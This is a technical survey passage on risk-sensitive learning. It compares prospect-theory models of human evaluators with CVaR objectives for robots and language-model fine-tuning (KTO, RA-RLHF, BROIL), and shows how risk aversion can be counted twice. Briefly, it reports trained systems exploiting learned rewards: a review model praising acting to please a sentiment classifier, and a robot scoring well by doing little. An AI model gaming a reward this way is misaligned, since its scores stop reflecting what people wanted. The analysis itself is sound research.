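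These studies are good evidence that people avoid risk in such tasks, but weaker evidence for CPT. Kwon and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy on the same choices they had used to fit the models. With two options, the choices in each condition reduce to one percentage, which a model with six free parameters can match easily. The 1992 parameters would also have wrongly predicted a preference for the unstable tower. Under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula, the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, because the formula overweights a 20% chance of a large gain. CPT matches the choices only because the fitted parameters can differ from the standard ones. Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra parameters can overfit when data are scarce.

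People also don't share one set of parameters. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, a little below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured loss aversion in 3,000 people across three representative surveys of the US population. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles with a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly with students, had found that 70% to 90% of participants were loss averse.

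This variation in λ mostly affects how strongly evaluators prefer route B to route A, rather than which route they prefer. Route A's value is −6.9 with λ = 1.955 and −0.4 with λ = 1, both below route B's 2.6. An evaluator who distorts probabilities in the same way would choose route A only if their λ were below about 0.56. But a single λ fitted to a mixed group is a compromise that may describe few of its members. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes a related problem with the reward itself: when preferences differ between groups, a Bradley–Terry model implicitly combines them by a rule that nobody chose.

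### Coherent risk measures as models of people

CPT is one possible model of how people weigh risk. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte et al., 2017) instead uses coherent risk measures, the class that includes CVaR. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from demonstrations, usually by assuming that the person maximises expected reward. The paper's method also infers the person's risk measure. Majumdar and Pavone, two of its co-authors, also argued for coherent risk measures as objectives for robots.

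They use the dual form, in which a coherent measure is the lowest expected return over a set of probability distributions. They start with all possible probability distributions over the outcomes and use the demonstrations to narrow the set.

Route A has the higher mean only if the collision probability is below 6.4%. If a person takes route A, they consider no collision probability above 6.4%, so the learner can discard those values. A person who takes route B must consider at least one value above 6.4%. For a continuous action such as steering, the learner uses the condition that no small change would improve the result to form a linear program, whose solution removes part of the remaining set. In a simulated test with known rewards, ten demonstrations were enough to predict the person's actions closely. If the reward weights are also unknown, the method can estimate them together with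 the set.

Singh and colleagues then tested a version for longer tasks on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person followed a leading car as closely as possible without hitting it. The car switched to a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds, drawn at random with probabilities that the participants did not know. The researchers fitted the models to one minute of driving and tested them on another.

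The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance more accurately than a risk-neutral model for all ten drivers, reducing the error by 2.6% to 22%, or about 11% on average. The reduction was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader and behaved as if the chance of the leader braking were between 50% and 85%, rather than the actual 30%. The two models did about equally well for a driver who stayed about three car lengths behind and seemed risk-neutral. Unlike in Kwon and colleagues' studies, overfitting can't easily explain the improvement, because the test used new driving data.

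Singh and colleagues argue that a risk-neutral model could not match the risk-sensitive one just by using different reward weights. For the most cautious driver, they say, both models had very similar fitted weights, yet the risk-sensitive model predicted far better. The weight for staying behind the leader was in fact about twice as large in the risk-sensitive model, but the fitting could have given the risk-neutral model that larger weight too and did not.

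The fitted set may reflect a mistaken belief as well as a dislike of risk. Under CVaR, the set always includes the true probabilities. The cautious driver's range of 50% to 85% leaves out the true 30%, so no risk level α reproduces this driver's behaviour. Another driver gave braking a much lower probability than its true one. Singh and colleagues treat risk and uncertainty about the probabilities together, which is enough to predict what a driver will do. A robot that serves the driver might need to distinguish a false belief from a dislike of risk, because it could correct the belief but should perhaps respect the dislike.

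A method can therefore use the same formula to make a robot cautious or to describe how a person weighs risk. CPT can also serve as a robot's own objective. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) trained agents to minimise a CPT-based cost so that they would behave like a human operator.

| Formula | As the robot's objective | As a model of a person |
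|---|---|---|
| Coherent measure, such as CVaR | the methods in the earlier sections | Singh and colleagues |
| CPT | Ramasubramanian and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues, Tung and colleagues |

A model of a person should predict that person's choices, including the unwise ones, whereas an objective should lead to behaviour that the designer can defend. Ramasubramanian and colleagues point out that cumulative prospect theory (CPT) does not give a coherent risk measure, because it violates translation invariance and subadditivity. A robot that maximised CPT value would also gamble when a loss was likely, as people do, which safety engineers seldom want.

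A robot that models people correctly may also have to be more careful around those who take risks. In Kwon and colleagues' opening example, an autonomous car needs to turn left across the path of an approaching driver as the light turns yellow. If the driver tends to take risks, the car should wait. This caution comes from predicting the driver's behaviour, so the car's own objective can be risk-neutral.

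### KTO and prospect theory

A method for training language models has made prospect theory well known in machine learning. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, train a model on outputs that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. The method needs no pairs of outputs and no separate reward model. For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, it defines

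$$z = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(k\,(z - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(k\,(z_0 - z)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and adjusts the model to raise the average *v*. Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed earlier version. The quantity *z* measures how much more likely the new model is to produce the output, *z*₀ is an estimate of the average of *z* over the new model's own outputs, and *k* sets how quickly *v* levels off.

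KTO takes its reference point from prospect theory, and also a value function that flattens out in both directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the theory's power function with the logistic function σ because the power function made training numerically unstable. Because the value function flattens, examples far from the reference point hardly affect training. This helps if they are mislabelled, but it can also cause the model to ignore difficult examples.

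Loss aversion, which here means giving undesirable outputs more weight than desirable ones, is optional. The weights λ<sub>D</sub> (desirable) and λ<sub>U</sub> (undesirable) are both 1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally found it best to give desirable outputs 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. They suggest giving undesirable outputs more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

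KTO leaves out probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues reason that people do not see the full range of outputs a model could produce, so they have no probabilities to distort. The same reasoning applies when evaluators compare finished trips. But without probability weighting, KTO does not model how an evaluator would judge an action with a 5% chance of a collision. Its gains and losses are changes in a text's log-probability, which evaluators do not see.

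On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs of answers. Removing the reference point from KTO lowered its score to 49.5%. These results support the shape of the training objective, but they do not measure anyone's attitude to risk.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore probability weighting in *Humanline*. To imitate the overweighting of extreme outcomes, they exclude some words in an output from training, depending on how far each word's probability has moved from the reference model's. They had no measurements of how people perceive the probabilities of texts, so they assumed the same distortion as for sums of money. With this change, training on existing data worked as well as training on fresh outputs from the model for tasks such as following instructions. Again, this result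 is evidence about training and doesn't show how people weigh probabilities.

Gong and colleagues adapted the KTO objective to robot control. Evaluators label short segments of behaviour as safe or unsafe and also compare segments by how well the robot does its task. The policy learns from the comparisons under a constraint based on the labels. A segment's score is the discounted sum of the log-probability ratios of its actions, and the reference point is the average score in the data. As in KTO, each label applies to behaviour that has already happened. If evaluators judge only by the outcome, they will label 19 of 20 trips on route A as safe.

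## Combining a CVaR objective with a reward learned from people

A robot can learn its reward from evaluators and then maximise the CVaR of that reward. If the evaluators were cautious and the learning algorithm wrongly attributes their caution to a stronger dislike of collisions, the learned reward will penalise collisions too heavily, and the CVaR objective will then add further caution.

### The robot's goal and the person's judgement

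| | CVaR objective | Prospect-theory model of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | what the robot should achieve | how a person judges uncertain outcomes |
| Where it acts | after the reward is learned, when training the policy | before that, when turning choices into a reward |
| What fixes its parameters | the designer's choice of α | data on people's choices |
| How it fails | the robot is too timid or too bold for its task | the reward is wrong, and so is every policy trained on it |

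A bad choice of α is fairly easy to correct, because the designer can retrain with another value and keep the reward. An error in the evaluator model is harder to notice, and it affects even choices with certain outcomes. Data about people can refute the evaluator model but not α, because α is a decision about how careful the robot should be.

The same formula can serve either purpose. Lepel and Barakat (2024) note in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* that CVaR is a special case of the value that cumulative prospect theory (CPT) assigns to a gamble.

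### Counting the same caution twice

This illustrative example is not taken from the cited papers. An evaluator follows CPT with the 1992 parameters and values a collision at −100. Route A yields 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. The evaluator is asked to compare route A with certain losses of different sizes, and finds it as bad as a sure loss of about 4.8.

A learner that assumes expected utility treats −4.8 as the route's mean reward. If it holds the value of a successful trip at 10, the value *c* of a collision must satisfy

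$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05\,c = -4.8$$

which gives *c* ≈ −286. The designer, who wants a careful robot, then trains it for CVaR at α = 0.1. Collisions make up half of the worst tenth of runs, so route A scores (−286 + 10)/2 = −138. With the evaluator's own value for a collision, it would score −45. The figure of −286 already contains the evaluator's caution, and CVaR adds the designer's.

Raising α to about 0.27 would bring the score back to −45. But changing α cannot correct choices between guaranteed outcomes, such as a collision and a loss of 200.

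The learned penalty also depends on the question. If the question had been about a route with a 1% chance of a collision, the learned penalty would have been about −1,000, because CPT overweights a 1% chance nearly sixfold and a 5% chance less than two and a half times. The learner can also underestimate a loss. The same evaluator considers a 90% chance of losing 100 only as bad as a sure loss of 78.6, so the learner would infer a value of −87 for the loss of 100.

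### The four combinations

The learner can assume that people maximise expected utility or follow CPT, and the robot can maximise the mean or CVaR. The last two columns below give the highest collision rate at which the robot would still choose route A over route B, which always returns 3. The CPT learner uses the 1992 parameters, and the true value of a collision is −100 throughout.

| Evaluator follows | Learner assumes | Learned value of a collision | Risk-neutral robot | CVaR robot, α = 0.1 |
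|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPT | expected utility | −286 | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| CPT | CPT | −100 | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| expected utility | expected utility | −100 | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| expected utility | CPT | −13.8 | 29% | 2.9% |

Preference learning usually pairs a risk-neutral robot with a learner that assumes people maximise expected utility. If the evaluators instead follow cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the learned reward includes some of their risk aversion and makes the robot somewhat cautious unintentionally. How cautious it is depends on the questions they answered. Adding CVaR to the same learner counts risk aversion twice, once in the reward and once in the objective.

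A risk-neutral robot with a correct CPT model recovers the value of −100 but ignores the spread of outcomes. It takes route A when the collision rate is 5%, which the evaluator would refuse to do. That may be acceptable for a fleet whose owner cares only about the total over many trips. With a CVaR objective and a correct CPT model, the reward reflects what the evaluator values and α alone sets the caution, so this combination is preferable when both are wanted.

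The double-counting robot is far too cautious by the designer's objective but only slightly too cautious by the evaluator's own choices. If they chose the route themselves, the evaluator would take route A only if collisions happened in fewer than about 0.34% of trips. The double-counting robot's limit of 0.24% is closer to that than the 0.64% limit of the robot with the correct reward. This near match is a coincidence, since at α = 0.5 the double-counting robot's limit would be 1.2%.

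The bottom row of the table shows the dangerous case. An evaluator who weighs probabilities correctly judges route A to be as good as a certain 4.5. A learner that assumes people exaggerate small risks and losses will therefore assign almost no penalty to a collision. Estimating the risk parameters from the choices, as Tung and colleagues did, should reduce this error but did not eliminate it in their simulations. A designer should therefore have evidence that the evaluators follow CPT before correcting for it.

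### CVaR over uncertainty about the reward

Even with the right model of the evaluator, a few comparisons or demonstrations leave many rewards possible. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR to this uncertainty. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions *R*, usually one inferred from demonstrations. Write *v*(π, *R*) for the expected return of policy π if *R* is the true reward. BROIL then solves

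$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\,E_R\big[v(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{R}\big[v(\pi,R)\big]$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between average and bad cases. (It has nothing to do with the λ of loss aversion.) The worst fraction α now consists of possible rewards instead of runs.

Suppose the robot assigns 90% probability to a collision being worth −100 and 10% to its being worth −300. Route A has a mean return of 4.5 in the first case and −5.5 in the second. Its average over both cases is 3.5, which is higher than route B's. The CVaR of these mean returns at α = 0.1 is −5.5, so a robot with λ = 0 takes route B. Like Wang and Zhou's method for unknown physics, BROIL averages returns over individual runs before it computes the CVaR, so the robot takes route A once it is certain that a collision is worth −100.

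When the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known, the problem is a linear program. Brown and colleagues report solving tasks with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. A second version of BROIL subtracts the demonstrator's return from the robot's under the same reward, so the tail contains the rewards under which the robot does worst relative to the demonstrator.

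In their first experiment, which had no demonstrations, the robot had to decide when to replace parts in an ageing machine. Doing nothing had a low average cost, but the tail of the cost distribution grew heavier as the machine aged. At α = 0.01, the risk-neutral policy never replaced anything. The policy with λ = 0 always replaced parts at the oldest of four stages and sometimes at the two middle ones.

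In the second experiment, the only demonstration on a small grid stayed on white cells, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. The policy optimised for the average reward took a shortcut through the red cells. At α = 0.05 and λ = 0, the version that measures performance relative to the demonstrator avoided red cells altogether, while the basic version crossed one. White cells might carry a penalty too, so a long detour is also risky, and avoiding unfamiliar cells is not always the cautious choice.

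#### A policy-gradient version

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to continuous movements and unknown physics. Their method runs the current policy, scores the same trajectories under each of *N* sampled rewards *r*<sub>i</sub>, and estimates the policy's return *v*<sub>i</sub> under each. It then finds the VaR of these returns, σ*, and weights each action by

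$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(r_i)\,A_i\,\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i \le \sigma^*\}\Big)$$

where *A*<sub>i</sub> is how much better than usual the action is under reward *r*<sub>i</sub>. Rewards under which the current policy does badly therefore count for more. The extra rewards take more computation but no more trajectories.

As printed, the formula counts the full probability of the reward at the VaR, although only part of it may belong in the tail. If there are two possible rewards, the worse with probability 0.05 and the other with probability 0.95, then at α = 0.1 and λ = 0 each should have a weight of 0.5, but the formula gives 0.5 to the worse reward and 9.5 to the other. The error is small when there are thousands of equally likely samples. Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable for λ near zero and suspect that the formula's abrupt cut-off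 is the cause. The miscounting may also contribute when there are few possible rewards.

In the TrashBot test, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish while staying out of a grey border zone. It learned from only three comparisons between trajectories that a person had driven. With the CVaR objective at α = 0.05 and λ = 0.8, it collected an average of 8.4 pieces per run. A robot that maximised the average of the same inferred rewards collected 1.6, and one that used the single most likely reward collected 2.6. The average reward gave staying on white ground about as much weight as collecting rubbish, so the robot that maximised it could score well by doing little. Some of the possible rewards penalised white ground, so the CVaR objective ruled this strategy out.

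RAIL, an imitation method that applies CVaR to trajectories under one learned reward, collected only 1.1. Guarding against unlucky trajectories does not help when the uncertainty is about what the person wants.

Javed and colleagues also trained a simulated arm from five comparisons, none of which showed the arm entering a region of unknown value. Their policy spent 1.7 steps per run in that region, compared with 13.5 for the policy trained on the average reward. In the Atari game Boxing, their method scored 23.9, while no other method averaged above 1.7. Each of these two tests used three training runs. For TrashBot and Boxing, they reported results for the best λ they tried, which favours their method, though the TrashBot gap over ten runs looks too large for this choice to explain.

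#### Why it does not correct a shared bias

If every evaluator follows CPT, the learner assumes expected utility, and all the questions concern route A, each further answer concentrates the distribution around a collision value of −286. Eventually no uncertainty is left for CVaR to act on, and the robot maximises the mean of the wrong reward.

With little data, the distribution may still include −100. But the tail for route A consists of the harshest penalties, so CVaR moves the value the robot uses further from the evaluator's. When the bias makes a loss look too mild, as with the 90% chance of losing 100, the distribution settles near −87 and gives the true value almost no probability. CVaR can put more weight on unlikely values, but it cannot correct this error because the learner has effectively ruled out the true value.

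Brown and colleagues want policies that can be safer than the demonstrations, and they do not try to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Their inference allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. Collecting more data tends to cancel out random mistakes but not a shared bias.

### Fine-tuning language models on their worst outputs

Developers fine-tune language models with a similar procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a policy-gradient method trains the language model to earn high reward without changing too much from its starting point. The language model usually receives a single reward, at the end of the text.

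In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) introduce RA-RLHF, which trains on the worst outputs. Each update generates one continuation for each prompt in a batch and applies PPO to the lowest-scoring fraction α. The fraction starts at the whole batch and shrinks gradually, as in Greenberg and colleagues' schedule. RA-RLHF is therefore close to the tail-only PPO that return capping was compared with.

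RA-RLHF was tested on writing positive continuations of film reviews and non-toxic continuations of offensive text. On the most negative review prompts, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after RA-RLHF. RA-RLHF also reduced toxicity on the worst prompts more than ordinary RLHF did. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of ordinary texts, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. In a separate comparison, reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

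Texts with high scores were not always sensible. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the RA-RLHF model continues the review by praising the acting. The sentiment classifier gives this a high score, and a stricter tail objective only pushes the model harder towards high classifier scores.

In RA-RLHF, the designer sets the risk attitude by choosing α. The method does not represent how the people whose feedback trained the reward model weigh uncertain outcomes.

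#### One model with an adjustable risk level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the risk level α after training. The language model takes α as an input, and a second network predicts the threshold *y* in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each prompt and risk level. A small network uses α to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's attention weights, which adds about 1% to the language model's parameters.

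They also compute CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, while RA-RLHF ranks the whole batch together. Suppose one prompt in ten always leads to a toxic response and the others never do. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the pooled responses is entirely toxic. The prompt-by-prompt objective equals the ordinary mean, because the reward doesn't vary between responses to the same prompt. The pooled version therefore puts more pressure on hard prompts, while the prompt-by-prompt version puts more on rare bad answers to any prompt. Liu and colleagues describe RA-RLHF's objective as prompt-by-prompt too, but the original algorithm pools the batch.

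They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at levels in between. Each score below is the CVaR at the level in its column heading, and higher is better. The first task is avoiding harmful responses, and the second is continuing film reviews positively.

| Model | Harm, α = 0.2 | Harm, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate RA-RLHF model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
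| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| No fine-tuning, level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The adjustable model performs nearly as well as models trained for each level. But on harm, the model trained only at α = 0.1 does almost as well at both levels, so caution sacrifices little performance on this task and adjusting the level gains little. On reviews, the adjustable model is better by 0.11 at α = 0.8, but the standard deviation across the five training runs is at least 0.2 for both models.

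These results come from a model with 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, though Liu and colleagues also tested models with up to 8 billion. Judgments from a separate language model broadly matched the ranking. No people rated the outputs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training against a learned score can produce superficial improvements.

With a CVaR objective, whoever sets α, possibly the user, chooses the risk attitude directly, and the method does not infer it from people's choices. KTO's value function does not represent any particular person's risk attitude, because Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend its settings based on benchmark performance. The function's curve still matters for training, as replacing it with a straight line reduced the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1.

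Counting risk aversion twice is less of a danger when raters judge finished texts, as with finished trips, but advice is an exception. A rater who marks down an answer for recommending a treatment with a 5% chance of serious harm is judging a gamble, so the reward model will learn that rater's attitude to risk. Fine-tuning on the lower tail of that reward then adds the designer's own risk aversion.

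### A policy gradient that adopts people's attitudes

Instead of removing people's risk attitudes from the reward, a designer can make them the machine's objective. Lepel and Barakat maximise the CPT value of the total return, with the value function and probability weighting taken as known from surveys or earlier studies. The gradient has the familiar form

$$\nabla_\theta J = E\big[\varphi(X)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

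in which φ(*X*) replaces the return *X*. If *u*⁺ and *u*⁻ are the subjective sizes of a gain and a loss, *w*₊ and *w*₋ are the two weighting functions, and *X*′ is the return of another run of the same policy, then

$$\varphi(x) = \int_0^{u^+(x)} w_+'\big(P(u^+(X') > z)\big)\,dz \;-\; \int_0^{u^-(x)} w_-'\big(P(u^-(X') > z)\big)\,dz$$

The slopes *w*′ measure how much the CPT value changes when an outcome becomes slightly more likely. For a policy that always takes route A, the 1992 parameters give φ = 13.2 for a successful trip and −151 for a collision. The probabilities in φ are unknown in practice, so the algorithm estimates them by sorting the returns of a second batch of runs.

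When probabilities are distorted, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, which is never necessary to maximise the mean in a finite task. It may also depend on the reward collected so far, but Lepel and Barakat prove that it needs only that running total, the current state and the time step.

They guarantee convergence only to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy. In the example above, a trip on route B has φ = 4.6, while trips on route A average 5.0. The update therefore favours route A, even though route A has a CPT value of −8.9 and route B has a CPT value of 2.6. This false peak disappears if the policy takes route B in about 0.6% of runs, so it is much narrower than the one for CVaR.

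Lepel and Barakat's clearest test is a pair of one-step choices. In the first, the agent can gain 2 for certain or flip a coin to gain 5 or nothing. In the second, it can lose 2 for certain or flip a coin to lose 5 or nothing. An ordinary policy gradient chose the option with the higher mean both times, so it gambled on the gain and took the certain loss. A method with a fixed aversion to risk took the certain option both times. The agent based on cumulative prospect theory (CPT) took the certain gain but gambled on the loss, as people often do.

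The curved value function alone can produce this pattern, so we can learn little about probability weighting from the test. The test does distinguish CPT from CVaR, because a CVaR agent chooses the certain loss at every α. The CPT agent gambles to avoid a certain loss of 2, and loses 2.5 on average.

### Adopting people's attitudes or correcting for them

The case for adopting people's attitudes to risk is strongest when the person who holds them also bears the outcome. Lepel and Barakat use personal treatment for pain as an example of a CPT problem. A patient may prefer moderate relief to a treatment that works better on average but occasionally makes the pain much worse. A machine that maximised average relief would override that preference, which is hard to justify. Loss aversion may accurately reflect how bad a loss will feel. Brown and colleagues add a practical reason, although their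 own method does not adopt people's attitudes. A policy that is robust by its own measure may not match a person's intuition of what safe behaviour looks like.

However, some features of CPT look more like mistakes than values. If the robot knows that collisions happen on 5% of trips, acting as though the figure were 11.9% seems indefensible. Another weakness is that whoever sets the reference point can change the decision without changing the possible outcomes. An agent that starts with 5 points and faces the second choice above can finish with 3 for certain, or flip a coin to finish with 5 or 0. Lepel and Barakat's CPT agent would take the certain 3 if its reference point were 0, but would gamble if it were 5.

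Lepel and Barakat warn that CPT methods could reinforce undesirable biases learned from data, use the wrong value or weighting functions, or help someone manipulate users. Adopting people's risk preferences is also hard to justify when others bear the risk. For example, a delivery company may be willing to gamble when it is behind schedule, but that doesn't justify letting its robot endanger a cyclist.

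One compromise is to keep the person's loss aversion but use the true probabilities. The robot would still choose route B, as the evaluator does. However, the learner would have to separate the person's loss aversion from how they weight probabilities, and a few choices may not be enough to do that. Some people also have reasons to discount a stated probability, such as distrust of the company that measured it.

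A designer who corrects for an evaluator's loss aversion and then sets α = 0.1 has replaced one attitude to risk with another. The new attitude is explicit and never risk-seeking, so it is the better default for a robot that operates in public. But for a machine that manages one person's pain or savings, that person's informed choices seem a better guide than a designer's α.
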